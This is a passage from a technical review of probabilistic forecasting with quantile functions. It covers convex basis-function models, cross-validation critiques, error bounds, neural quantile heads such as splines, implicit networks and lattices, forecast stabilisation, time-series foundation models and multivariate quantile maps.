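where each gᵣ is a nonnegative combination of a constant and the basis quantile functions, and each h is a nonnegative combination of B-splines in one input. With R = 10 and six inputs this takes 640 numbers.

The fitting algorithm starts from an initial guess and solves for the factors of one input while holding all the others fixed. It does the same for each remaining input, and then for the functions of p. Each step is a convex problem of the kind described above, and no step can raise the loss. The whole problem isn't convex, so Peng and Uryasev recommend trying several starting points. Because the pinball loss has kinks, the algorithm can also stall at a point where changing two factors together would still lower the loss.

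The decomposition also ties location to spread. All the factors have to be nonnegative, so Peng and Uryasev add a constant to the outcomes to make the location positive. With R = 1, the inputs multiply the whole shifted distribution by a single number, so its location and spread change by the same percentage. In the electricity example, the median rises by 29% between 20°C and 30°C while the standard deviation rises by 150%, which no single term can reproduce. After subtracting 567 MWh, the value at which all the quantile lines meet, both rise by 150% and one term fits exactly, but a forecaster who adds an arbitrary constant will need more terms.

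Peng and Uryasev tested the algorithm on a related model for the average outcome above each quantile, with R equal to 1, 3 and 10. It converged within a few rounds for all three values, and a higher R gave a lower final loss. However, they measured that loss on the fitting data, where a richer model should do better, and used only two inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the reduction improves prediction in the high-dimensional problems it is meant for.

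### The consumer-price experiment

In the 2023 preprint, Peng and Uryasev tested the full convex model on US consumer prices from January 1957 to January 2023, just under 800 months. The model predicts the year-on-year percentage change in durable-goods prices from the changes in nondurable-goods and service prices in the same month. They rescaled each series to have a median of zero and an interquartile range of one. They used the normal quantile function and the two exponential tail functions, with the 12 levels and tail weights given above and a small penalty on differences between neighbouring spline coefficients. They mention both six and ten knots per input, which would give 400 or 784 coefficients. With 784, the model would have about as many coefficients as months of data, and the fit would depend heavily on the penalty.

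One of the two comparison models was Gaussian mixture regression, which mixes normal densities whose means depend on the inputs. The other was a generalized additive model, in which the four parameters of a skewed, heavy-tailed t distribution are smooth functions of the inputs. In ten-fold cross-validation, Peng and Uryasev fitted each model to nine tenths of the data and scored it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of outcomes inside each of six central intervals, the average absolute error of these percentages in percentage points, and the mean CRPS.

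| Model | 98% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | Average error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis functions | 97.7 | 89.5 | 74.1 | 50.8 | 29.7 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 0.215 |
| Gaussian mixture regression | 96.9 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 60.3 | 37.2 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 0.229 |
| Generalized additive model | 97.5 | 90.3 | 72.8 | 52.7 | 31.5 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 0.206 |

The average errors here are recomputed from the six percentages in each row. The preprint reports 0.3, 4.4 and 1.1 points. Letting positive and negative errors cancel gives 0.45, 4.55 and 1.33, which are closer but still don't match. By the recomputed averages, the basis-function model's coverage is barely better than the generalized additive model's. Even if months were independent, the share of outcomes inside a 70% interval would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

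The basis-function model had a lower CRPS than Gaussian mixture regression in all ten folds. The generalized additive model beat the basis-function model in nine folds but did much worse in the tenth, with a CRPS of 0.253 against 0.186. In three folds, some of the generalized additive model's forecasts had no finite CRPS. Peng and Uryasev left these out of its average, so the reported 0.206 is too favourable. They attribute the missing scores to infinite variances, but a finite CRPS only requires a finite mean, so either those forecasts had no finite mean or the calculation failed for another reason. The tail weights probably also worsened the basis-function model's CRPS, since its objective was not the score used in the comparison.

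A more serious problem is that Peng and Uryasev shuffled the months before dividing them into folds. A year-on-year change is the sum of twelve monthly changes, and neighbouring months share eleven of them. After shuffling, about 99% of test months have at least one immediate neighbour in the fitting data, with nearly the same inputs and outcome. A flexible model can therefore score well by reproducing the outcomes of neighbouring months. Holding out whole blocks of years would have been a fairer test and might have changed the ranking. The inputs also come from the same month as the outcome, so none of the models forecast ahead.

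For the 2025 version, Peng and Uryasev released code that draws quantile surfaces from the consumer-price data and runs the cross-validation on data from a combined-cycle power plant. The documentation describes the out-of-sample coverage as reasonably close to the ideal but gives no scores, so it doesn't show how the model compares with competing models.

### Standard errors when weights are zero

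Peng and Uryasev also state a large-sample theorem, adapted from Frumento and Bottai. As the number of observations n grows, the estimated coefficients become approximately normal around the true ones, with errors that shrink like 1/√n. This would justify the usual standard errors and confidence intervals. But the theorem assumes that the true coefficients lie in the interior of the allowed set, so none of the constrained coefficients can be exactly zero. That assumption fails if, for example, the model includes an unnecessary tail function, whose true weight is zero. Peng and Uryasev observe that their solutions are often sparse.

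Suppose that without the constraint, the estimate of a single weight would be normal around zero with standard error s. The constraint turns every negative estimate into zero, so the estimate is zero half the time and positive otherwise, with an average of 0.4s. Its distribution isn't normal, however large the sample, and the ordinary bootstrap fails here too. The constraint also affects the other coefficients. When a logistic weight can't go below zero, the weight on the normal function changes to compensate.

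The theorem also requires the objective to be twice differentiable, which a finite sum of pinball losses is not. Frumento and Bottai integrate over all quantile levels, which smooths out the kinks. The kinks remain on a grid, but standard quantile regression theory handles them by working with the expected loss. The conclusion should therefore still hold for interior solutions, though it needs a different proof.

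For data without inputs, *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) offers a method that works at the boundary. It starts from a confidence band for the distribution function, which needs no model, and keeps every parameter value whose quantile function is consistent with the band. With 1,000 observations, one standard 95% band extends 0.043 in probability on either side of the observed shares. The 500th smallest observation must therefore lie between the model's quantiles at about levels 0.457 and 0.543. If the model is linear in its coefficients, each such condition is a linear inequality, so a linear program can find the smallest and largest values of any coefficient that the band allows. The coverage guarantee holds in finite samples. However, this band puts no upper limit on quantiles above level 0.957, so the data restrict the upper tail only through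 the form of the model.

### Likelihood and Bayesian fitting

The classical alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that give the observed outcomes the highest density. The density at a quantile is one divided by the slope of the quantile function, which follows from differentiating F(Q(p)) = p:

f(y|x) = 1/Q′(p|x), at the level p for which Q(p|x) = y.

For a sum of basis functions, there is generally no formula for that level. For the hot evening with the added tail, 900 + 50z(p) + 30T(p), and a demand of 950 MWh, a numerical search finds p = 0.804. The slope Q′ there is 333, so the density is 0.0030 per MWh. The algorithm has to repeat this search for every observation each time it changes the coefficients. *Bayesian joint quantile autoregression* (2023) uses Brent's method, a standard root-finder, and *Bayesian Non-parametric Simultaneous Quantile Regression for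 Complete and Grid Data* (2016) notes that an increasing quantile function guarantees exactly one solution. The pinball objective does not need this search because it evaluates the function only at levels chosen in advance.

The likelihood is not generally convex in the coefficients either. Even for a single normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood contains log σ, which is concave. *Recursive Modified Pattern Search on High-dimensional Simplex* (2016), a paper on black-box optimization, includes a likelihood of this kind.

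Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently than minimizing the CRPS when the model is right. For a normal distribution, large-sample formulas show that minimizing the CRPS takes about 5% more data to estimate the mean as precisely as maximum likelihood does, and 24% more for the standard deviation. When the model is wrong, the two methods converge to different estimates. A normal distribution fitted to logistic outcomes has σ = 1.81 under maximum likelihood and 1.70 under the CRPS, because maximum likelihood matches the variance and gives distant outcomes more influence. Under the CRPS, a single outlier has only a bounded effect on the estimated mean and standard deviation. This robustness also allows a CRPS fit to assign zero density to outcomes that occur, which maximum likelihood rules out. A model with only bounded basis functions may produce such a fit.

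A likelihood also makes Bayesian fitting possible. *Joint Estimation of Quantile Planes over Arbitrary Predictor Spaces* (Yang and Tokdar, 2015) keeps the quantiles linear in the inputs at every level and prevents them from crossing anywhere in the region that the observed inputs span. Reich and colleagues had prevented crossing over the whole rectangle enclosing that region. When the inputs are strongly correlated, this forces the quantiles to be nearly parallel where the data are. Yang and Tokdar rewrite the coefficients using almost unconstrained functions and give these functions Gaussian process priors.

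The fitting algorithm draws thousands of plausible sets of coefficients by changing them at random and accepting or rejecting each change according to the likelihood and the prior. With 1,000 observations and seven inputs, 1,000 likelihood evaluations took two seconds. A run of 10,000 rounds with ten updates each would therefore take a little over three minutes, which is slow compared with a single quantile regression but still practical. For larger problems, *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) still lists heavy computation as a drawback of several joint Bayesian methods.

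Yang and Tokdar simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations with one input, and another 100 with seven inputs. They compared their method with separate regressions and the method of Reich and colleagues. Their method had the lowest average error at every quantile level with one input and nearly the lowest with seven. Its 95% intervals contained the true coefficients close to 95% of the time. The true quantiles were linear in every case, as the method assumes.

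The draws also give the uncertainty of any comparison between levels. In data on 315 patients, Yang and Tokdar estimated how diet and habits relate to beta-carotene in the blood. The intervals for individual slopes left it unclear whether the effects were stronger at high quantiles. Intervals for the difference between the slopes at levels 0.9 and 0.1, taken from the same draws, showed that the effects of frequent vitamin use and body mass index were stronger at the high level. The convex fit gives a single set of coefficients, so it would need another method to answer that question.

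### Error bounds for CRPS minimization

Recent theory gives guarantees for CRPS fitting that don't depend on an interior solution. Dombry and Zaoui, in *Distributional regression*, consider the excess CRPS of a fitted model over the true conditional distribution, which equals the average squared distance between the two distribution functions. One part of it is approximation error, the excess that would remain with the best possible parameters. The other part is estimation error, which comes from having finite data. For a model with K parameters and outcomes whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, they prove that the expected estimation error is at most

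2√(c(K log n + log 2)/n)

once n is large enough, where c depends on the spread of the outcomes and the size of the forecasts.

The main examples are normal distributions whose parameters depend on the inputs, directly or through a neural network, but the argument also applies to the basis-function model. The theorem requires that a small change in the parameters cause only a small change in the forecast distribution, measured by the average distance between the quantile functions. If the model is linear in its coefficients, this condition holds whenever the basis functions have finite means and the forecaster bounds the coefficients, even if some coefficients are zero.

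The bound is far too loose for choosing a sample size. For a normal distribution with two unknown parameters and 1,000 observations, setting both spread constants in c equal to the standard deviation gives a bound of 2.7 standard deviations. The usual large-sample approximation gives an excess of about 0.0004. That approximation assumes the model is correct, in which case the excess shrinks like 1/n, while the bound also holds for wrong models.

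Heavier tails weaken the guarantee, and the first theorem does not cover even the exponential tail functions. If one assumes only that the r-th moments are bounded, the rate becomes n to the power −r/(2(r + K)). With r = 2 and 400 coefficients, ten times as much data would lower the bound by 0.6%. Exponential tails have moments of every order, so a forecaster can recover nearly the original rate by choosing a large r, though the constant in the bound also depends on r.

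Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee (2025), in *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression*, obtain faster rates for a different convex problem. They model the distribution function instead of the quantile function. At each threshold, they code each outcome as one if it fell below the threshold and zero otherwise, then fit the probabilities to these values by least squares. This also minimizes the CRPS, because the CRPS is a squared error in the distribution function. If the outcomes are bounded and a higher input never makes low outcomes more likely, the expected error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter. Under some other constraints, the fitted probabilities can fall as the threshold rises, which is the counterpart of quantile crossing. Sorting the probabilities fixes this without weakening the bound.

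These rates don't carry over to sums of basis quantile functions, because the proof requires a convex set of distribution functions. For example, averaging the distribution functions of N(0,1) and N(4,1) gives a two-peaked mixture, which no weighted sum of normal quantile functions can represent.

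## Neural networks that output a quantile function

Products of splines need millions of coefficients for six inputs, and a sales forecaster may want to use each of the last 364 days as an input. A neural network can handle that many inputs because it condenses the inputs x into a list of features h(x), from which its last layers compute the forecast. The fitting problem is no longer convex, so the result depends on the starting values and the training settings. The main designs differ in how they compute quantiles from the features, and not all of them keep the quantiles in order.

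### Spline quantile functions

Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs*, use a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a series one step at a time and updates its features at each step. The features set the parameters of a piecewise-linear quantile function. If its L pieces start at the levels d₁ = 0 < d₂ < … < d_L, called knots, the function is

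Q(p|x) = γ + Σₗ (βₗ − βₗ₋₁) max(p − dₗ, 0), with β₀ = 0.

Here γ is the lowest value the outcome can take, and βₗ is the slope of piece l. The network can output any number for γ, but an activation function in its last layer makes every slope nonnegative. In the original design, the network also outputs the knots.

Suppose that for the hot evening of the electricity example the network outputs γ = 780, knots at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and slopes of 340, 140 and 340. The function then rises from 780 MWh to 865 at level 0.25, to 935 at level 0.75 and to 1,020 at level 1. Its 0.9-quantile is

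780 + 340 × 0.9 − 200 × 0.65 + 200 × 0.15 = 986 MWh.

The true value is 964, so a single straight piece is too coarse for the top quarter of the distribution. The density is one divided by the slope, so this forecast is a histogram with three bars. The middle bar has a density of 0.0071 per MWh, and the outer two have a density of 0.0029. The forecast assigns no probability below 780 or above 1,020.

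The second coefficient in the sum is −200, although all the slopes are positive. Requiring the coefficients themselves to be nonnegative would be simpler, but Van Belle and colleagues point out that this is too restrictive. The slope could then only increase with the level, so the density could only fall as demand rose, which rules out any bell-shaped distribution.

With fixed knots, this is the basis-function model with ramps as the basis quantile functions and a neural network in place of the spline weight functions. The quantiles stay in order for every input because the activation function acts on whatever the earlier layers output. B-spline weights guarantee this only within the range where the forecaster defines them. However, the activation function makes the optimization problem non-convex even in the last layer's parameters.

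Training minimizes the CRPS, which has an exact formula here because the distribution function is also piecewise linear. If the gap between the distribution function and the step at the outcome changes linearly from a to b over an interval of width w, the squared gap contributes w(a² + ab + b²)/3 to the CRPS. If demand is 900 MWh, the four intervals contribute 1.77, 5.10, 5.10 and 1.77, and the CRPS is 13.75 MWh.

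### Incremental quantile functions

Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, fix the levels p₁ < … < p_K in advance and let the network output the gaps between the quantiles:

Q(p₁|x) = a linear function of h(x),

Q(pₖ|x) = Q(pₖ₋₁|x) + sₖ(h(x)), with sₖ ≥ 0.

Each sₖ is a small network that ends in a nonnegative activation function. For the hot evening and the levels 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the correct outputs would be a first quantile of 784 MWh and increments of 52, 64, 64 and 52 MWh. This model is the gap model used earlier to prevent crossing, with a network computing the gaps.

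The function joins neighbouring quantiles with straight lines and continues with an exponential tail at each end, so it has a value at every quantile level. Park and colleagues train it on the exact CRPS of the whole curve. An ordinary quantile head is trained on the sum of pinball losses at its chosen levels only, so the curve between them does not affect training. Both heads have the same number of outputs.

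A second version, the incremental spline quantile function, adds movable knots between the fixed levels, so it can bend where a straight line would be too coarse. It has more parameters and, according to Park and colleagues, needs more tuning.

### The quantile level as an input

An implicit quantile network takes the level p as an extra input and returns the quantile at that level. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers had used it to predict the distribution of future rewards. The network first computes 64 cosines of p, cos(πip) for i from 0 to 63. The cosines with small i distinguish low levels from high ones, and those with large i distinguish neighbouring levels, so the network can represent a quantile function that rises steeply over a narrow range.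 A layer converts the cosines into a vector φ(p) with one entry per feature. The network multiplies each feature by the matching entry of 1 + φ(p), and two further layers turn the products into a quantile.

For each observation, training draws a level at random between 0 and 1 and minimizes the pinball loss at that level. The average of this loss over all levels is half the CRPS, so over many draws, training minimizes the same objective as for a spline quantile function, without a grid of levels or an exact formula for the CRPS. The random levels add noise to each training step.

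The quantiles can cross, as they can with an ordinary quantile head. Gouttes and colleagues use simulation to avoid publishing crossed quantiles. They draw 100 random levels, compute the output at each and take the quantiles of the 100 results. For the first step ahead, this is rearrangement on a random grid of levels. The random draws add sampling error. If the true distribution is the normal distribution for the hot evening, the standard error of a 0.9-quantile from 100 draws is about 8.5 MWh. Computing the outputs on an evenly spaced grid of levels and then sorting them would avoid most of this error.

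### Building the order in

A network guarantees that its quantiles are in order at every level only if its output is nondecreasing in the input p. One method uses a second network with positive output as the derivative of the quantile function and integrates it over p. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues, 2025) uses lattices instead. A lattice is a table of learned numbers with an interpolation rule. With one feature and the level as inputs, the smallest table has four entries, one for each combination of a low or high feature value and a low or high level. The interpolated quantiles are in order exactly when, for both feature values, the entry at the high level is at least as large as the entry at the low level. The interpolation then blends two valid quantile functions, as in the electricity example for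 temperatures between 20°C and 30°C.

A table with k values for each of D inputs has k^D entries, which is over a million for two values and 20 inputs. Erdmann and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network to condense the previous 96 hours of observations and feed the result to many small lattices, each of which also receives the quantile level. They forecast solar irradiance for the next 36 hours. The constrained network, which guarantees that the quantiles are in order, was at least as accurate as an unconstrained one. It was also more accurate than another type of monotone network that had outperformed lattices on tasks outside forecasting.

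Theory has advanced further for networks that output quantiles at fixed levels. In *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) use a network that outputs the average of K quantiles and the gaps between neighbouring ones. To make the gaps positive, they apply a function that adds 1 to a positive number and replaces a negative number g by exp(g). They avoid the more common ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, because it can make neighbouring quantiles equal. However, some outcomes do have equal quantiles. For example, if a shop sells none of a product on 40% of days, the 0.1- and 0.3-quantiles of daily sales should both be zero.

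Suppose the true quantiles are β times differentiable functions of d inputs, where β need not be a whole number. Shen and colleagues prove that with N observations and a network of suitable size, the expected excess pinball loss, averaged over the K levels, is at most

C K² (log N)⁷ N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where C depends on β and d. Apart from the logarithms, no method can achieve a faster rate for all functions this smooth. With β = 2.5 and five inputs, the last factor is 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. With 20 inputs it takes 32 times as much. If the inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension, as lagged values of a smooth series might, a smaller effective dimension replaces d.

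The theorem suggests that keeping quantiles in order need not reduce accuracy, but it is a poor guide to building a network. For β = 2.5 and five inputs, the architecture in the proof has at least 70,875 layers. Shen and colleagues note that other shapes also achieve the rate if their number of parameters grows suitably with N. The result also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the data, which gradient descent may not do.

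### How the early designs performed

Gasthaus and colleagues tested their spline networks on synthetic and real data, and Gouttes and colleagues later built a similar synthetic test to compare splines with implicit quantiles. They generated 10,000 series of 48 independent values from a distribution with three peaks and trained each network five times. The implicit network had an average CRPS of 0.776, compared with 0.780 for a spline with 50 pieces. Both captured nearly the whole distribution, and the difference is too small to matter for most uses.

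The differences were larger on real data. The next table gives the CRPS for 321 hourly series of electricity use, 862 hourly series of road traffic and 9,535 daily series of Wikipedia page views. DeepAR is a recurrent network that outputs the parameters of a chosen distribution, here Student's t. It used the same recurrent layers and training settings as the spline and implicit networks. Exponential smoothing is a classical method, which Gouttes and colleagues fitted to each series separately.

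| Dataset | Spline | Implicit | DeepAR, Student-t | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.076 |
| Traffic | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.427 |
| Wikipedia | 0.283 | 0.207 | 0.235 | 0.788 |

The implicit network did best on all three datasets, but a flexible quantile function was not always better than a fixed distribution. The Student-t network beat the spline on two of the three and had the best score for 95% intervals on the electricity data. Gouttes and colleagues did not tune the settings and trained for only ten epochs, which may have favoured whichever output head learns fastest.

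Park and colleagues attached five different heads to one convolutional forecaster, MQ-CNN, which predicts all future steps at once. They used nine datasets, five training levels and four training runs per head. The scores below are pinball losses averaged over levels and scaled by the size of the outcomes. The last column shows how often the ordinary quantile head's forecasts crossed.

| Dataset | Ordinary head | Increments | Increments with splines | Spline | Normal | Crossing |
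|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.129 | 1.3% |
| Traffic | 1.483 | 1.310 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.154 | 42.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.360 | 0.05% |
| M4 monthly | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.2% |

The increment head removed all crossing, and its accuracy was usually close to that of the ordinary head. There was little crossing to remove where training went well. The ordinary head's quantiles crossed most on the traffic data, where both heads did worse at the median than forecasting zero for every hour. With the usual scaling, the zero forecast scores 1, while the ordinary head scored 1.26 and the increment head 2.05. Crossing was a symptom of this failure, so the increment head's forecasts were still not useful even though their quantiles were in order.

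The best result in the table is probably an error. Park and colleagues report an average of 0.051 for increments with splines on Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four runs. The standard deviation of four nonnegative numbers, computed by dividing by four, can't exceed √3 ≈ 1.73 times their mean, and reaches that limit only when three of them are zero. The reported standard deviations are about at this limit at every level. Three runs therefore seem to have been averaged in as zeros, a score no forecaster could achieve on real data. The fourth would have scored about 0.20, which is worse than the ordinary head.

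Park and colleagues attribute the spline's poor scores to its lack of tails and to its movable knots, which they consider too flexible to optimize well. Training must also have played a part. On electricity data from the same source, the spline's loss at the median was 0.51 in their experiment and 0.10 in that of Gouttes and colleagues, who put a different network around it. This difference between two tests of the same head is larger than most differences between heads.

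### Fixed knots and steadier forecasts

Van Belle and colleagues return to the spline but fix its knots. Their preliminary experiments supported Park and colleagues' view of movable knots. Quantile levels always run from 0 to 1, so the same fixed knots can be used for every series. The spline has 30 pieces, with knots 0.01 to 0.025 apart near both ends, where quantile functions usually bend most, and 0.05 apart in the middle.

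The network has five blocks in sequence for one dataset and ten for the other. Each block outputs an intercept and 30 nonnegative slopes for every future step. It also reconstructs part of its input, and the network subtracts this reconstruction before passing the remainder to the next block. All the blocks share the same knots, so the final forecast is the sum of their intercepts and slopes. Because the slopes are nonnegative, the quantiles stay in order, but later blocks can only widen the distribution or leave its width unchanged.

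Their main aim is to keep successive forecasts of the same day from jumping about. A shop that orders stock on Monday for Friday may have to pay to change the order when Tuesday's forecast differs, and in their newsvendor simulation steadier forecasts earned more at equal accuracy. They measure the change between two forecasts by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance between the quantile functions:

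W₁ = ∫ |Q_new(p) − Q_old(p)| dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the forecast for the hot evening has a mean of 900 MWh and a standard deviation of 50 MWh when made two days ahead, and a mean of 920 MWh and a standard deviation of 40 MWh when made one day ahead. The quantile at level p then changes by 20 − 10z(p) MWh, which is 33 MWh at level 0.1, 20 MWh at the median and 7 MWh at level 0.9. The average distance between the two forecasts' quantiles, taken over all levels, is 20.2 MWh.

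The extended method, StableSQF, produces two sets of forecasts at each training step, one from the latest data and one from data that end a period earlier. It then minimizes

(1 − λ) × average CRPS + λ × average W₁,

with both terms scaled by how much the series typically changes from one period to the next. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts. The penalty is easy to compute because the network gives both quantile functions explicitly. A model that produces its distribution by simulating paths would have to simulate twice at every training step.

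Van Belle and colleagues tested the method on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, up to six months ahead, and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the M5 competition, up to 14 days ahead. Without the penalty, the spline network was more accurate than exponential smoothing, whose CRPS was 7% to 8% higher on M4 and 5% higher on M5. The table shows how much the average W₁ between successive forecasts fell for a given loss of accuracy.

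| Increase in CRPS | Fall in W₁, M4 | Fall in W₁, M5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.1% | 60.4% |
| 1% | 29.9% | 65.0% |
| 2.5% | 44.5% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 68.9% | 91.5% |

The first improvements in stability reduce accuracy very little, and less on M5 than on M4 because new data improve the M5 forecasts less. Never updating the first forecast for each day raised the CRPS by 29.2% on M4 but only 4.3% on M5. These trade-offs were measured on the test data, where λ between 0.1 and 0.3 gave a loss of accuracy of up to 1%. A forecaster has to choose λ before seeing the outcomes and may not get the intended balance between stability and accuracy.

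A much simpler method does nearly as well as StableSQF. It trains the network for accuracy alone, then averages each new set of quantiles with the previous averaged set. On M4, equal weights reduced W₁ by 43.0% and raised the CRPS by 3.9%, so StableSQF was somewhat better. On M5, a weight of 0.75 on the old forecast reduced W₁ by 71.9% and raised the CRPS by 1.5%, about the same as StableSQF. For very stable forecasts, the simpler method did better. Never updating the M5 forecasts removed all the instability and raised the CRPS by 4.3%, while StableSQF raised it by 5% and still left 14% of the instability.

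StableSQF is more useful when only part of the distribution has to be stable. A shop that stocks up to a high quantile can penalize changes in the tails more than changes in the middle. At a 1% increase in overall CRPS on M4, the tail-weighted penalty reduced instability in the tails by 50.5%, compared with 39.9% for the even penalty, but it raised tail-weighted CRPS by 3.9% rather than 2.4%. Averaging old and new quantiles with one weight keeps them in order, but they could cross if the weight differs at each level.

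### Quantile heads in foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many unrelated series so that it can forecast a new series without further fitting. Many of the leading models use an ordinary quantile head with a short list of levels. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toto 2.0* why they switched to a quantile head. Their previous model for the software monitoring company Datadog output a mixture of Student-t distributions and was trained on the likelihood. As they enlarged the model and broadened its data, the mixture became numerically unstable, and training diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 2.0 instead outputs nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and is trained on their average pinball loss.

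One reason for the difference may be the gradients of the two losses. With a Student-t distribution of scale σ and 3 degrees of freedom, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the centre can reach 1.15/σ. That is 1.15 when σ is 1 but 115 when σ is 0.01, as it might be for a nearly constant series. The gradient of the pinball loss never exceeds 1 in size, but on either side of the outcome it does not change with the size of the miss. Khwaja and colleagues argue that the common AdamW optimizer has difficulty choosing step sizes from such gradients, and they train most of the network with a different optimizer.

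Quantiles also suit the way these models rescale their data. Server metrics can range from single digits to millions, so Toto 2.0 compresses large values roughly logarithmically before forecasting. Because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the same quantile on the new scale, the model can forecast on the compressed scale and convert each quantile back, whereas converting a mean back this way would give the wrong value.

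Toto 2.0 doesn't constrain the order of the quantiles during training, but it sorts them when it forecasts, which never increases the equally weighted pinball loss. With levels 0.1 apart, the true quantiles are usually far enough apart that a well-trained network should seldom cross them. Sorting nine numbers adds almost no computation to a model with billions of parameters, so there is no obvious reason to use a more elaborate head unless users need other quantile levels.

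The Toto 2.0 family has five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, the largest model had an average CRPS rank of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best foundation model from another developer. It also led on two other benchmarks. A model with a fixed quantile head can therefore achieve leading accuracy, but these results don't show how much the head contributed, because Khwaja and colleagues also changed the training data, the optimizer and the decoding method.

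Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aurora-X* that predicting only fixed quantile levels makes it hard to estimate other intervals or the tails. Of the 13 recent models they compare, they list only four, including their own, as giving continuous quantile functions or samples. Two of the four, Sundial and Aurora, generate random samples, which takes extra computation. Aurora-X has about a billion parameters and uses an implicit quantile head. The large network runs once, and only the small head runs again for each requested level.

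As in the earlier implicit networks, training draws levels at random and does not force the predicted quantiles to increase with the level. A user who requests the 0.90- and 0.91-quantiles could therefore receive a 0.90-quantile that is larger than the 0.91-quantile, and should sort them. This risk is greater than for Toto 2.0, because users can request levels as close together as they like.

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of Aurora-X with fixed quantiles, a mixture distribution and a sampling head. The rest of the network stayed the same, which isolates the effect of the head, but they scored only the median forecasts, so the results don't show which head gives the best distribution. Their comparison with other models also includes probabilistic scores. On TIME, a benchmark of newly collected data, the point forecasts of Aurora-X had a typical error 0.3% lower than those of Toto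 2.0.

### What separate quantile functions leave out

Most of these networks return one quantile function for each future step. Even if all of these functions are exactly right, they don't determine the distribution of a total or maximum over several steps, or of a change between steps. For example, a supplier with a battery may need the 0.9-quantile of total electricity demand from 5 to 7 p.m., which depends on the correlation between demand in the two hours as well as on each hour's distribution.

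| Correlation between the hours | Standard deviation of the total | 0.9-quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 71 | 1,891 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 1,922 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,928 |

The hourly forecasts are identical in all four rows. Adding the two 0.9-quantiles gives 1,928, which is right only if the hours always move together. The pinball loss and the CRPS, applied to each hour separately, can't distinguish the four cases, so a network trained on them doesn't learn which one is true.

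Park and colleagues generate a whole path by drawing one random level and using it at every step, so a path that starts at its 0.9-quantile stays at the 0.9-quantile. This assumes perfect dependence between steps, as in the last row of the table, and exaggerates the spread of totals whenever the dependence is weaker. It also understates how much demand can change from one hour to the next, and in the example demand would never change. Gouttes and colleagues note that extending their network to several series in the same way would assume that all the series are at the same quantile at each moment, which they call rather restrictive.

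Recurrent networks can learn the dependence between hours by forecasting one step at a time. The network draws a value for the first hour from its quantile function, then uses that value as an observation when it forecasts the second hour. If high demand at 5 p.m. usually leads to high demand at 6 p.m., a high draw for 5 p.m. shifts the 6 p.m. forecast upwards. Gouttes and colleagues forecast in this way, with a new random quantile level at each step. But the steps have to run in sequence, and errors can accumulate when the network continues from its own draws.

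Toto 2.0 avoids both problems by forecasting all steps in one pass, so it does not model the dependence between steps. For very long horizons it can also forecast in blocks, filling in the median of each block before it forecasts the next. The later quantiles then assume that the earlier values equalled their medians, which would make them too close together. For example, if a random walk has steps with standard deviation 1 and the model forecasts in blocks of 100 steps, the true standard deviation at step 101 is about 10, but a forecast that treats the median at step 100 as an observation would give 1. Khwaja and colleagues used the single pass for their benchmark results.

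A copula, a joint distribution for the quantile levels at the different steps, can add dependence afterwards. With a Gaussian copula, the forecaster draws correlated normal numbers, converts each to a level and looks up the quantile at that level in the forecast for its step. The forecasts for single steps don't change. Park and colleagues mention that Wen and Torkkola extended MQ-CNN with this method. In the two-hour example, a copula with correlation 0.8 gives the right total of 1,922, but the forecaster has to estimate that correlation, and it may differ between weekdays and holidays.

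A multivariate quantile function instead produces the whole path at once. It takes one random number per step, for example a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, and returns a vector of outcomes. To extend the idea of a nondecreasing function to vectors, one requires the map to be the gradient of a convex function of z. For any two vectors z and z′ it then satisfies

(Q(z|x) − Q(z′|x)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0,

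which in one dimension means that Q never decreases. For the two hours with correlation 0.8, the map is

demand from 5 to 6 p.m. = 900 + 44.7z₁ + 22.4z₂,

demand from 6 to 7 p.m. = 900 + 22.4z₁ + 44.7z₂.

Each hour has a standard deviation of 50, and the shared terms produce the correlation. A neural network built to be convex in z can represent more complicated maps, and its gradient gives the path. Training needs a score for whole paths, such as the energy score, which generalizes the CRPS by replacing absolute differences with distances between vectors.

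The forecaster can simulate totals, maxima and changes from such a model, but can no longer read an hourly quantile directly from it. Demand in the first hour depends on both z₁ and z₂, so setting z₁ to its 0.9-quantile doesn't give the 0.9-quantile of demand. Finding that quantile generally requires simulation. A path as a whole has no single 0.9-quantile because paths have no natural order from low to high.

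## Extreme quantiles beyond the fitted levels

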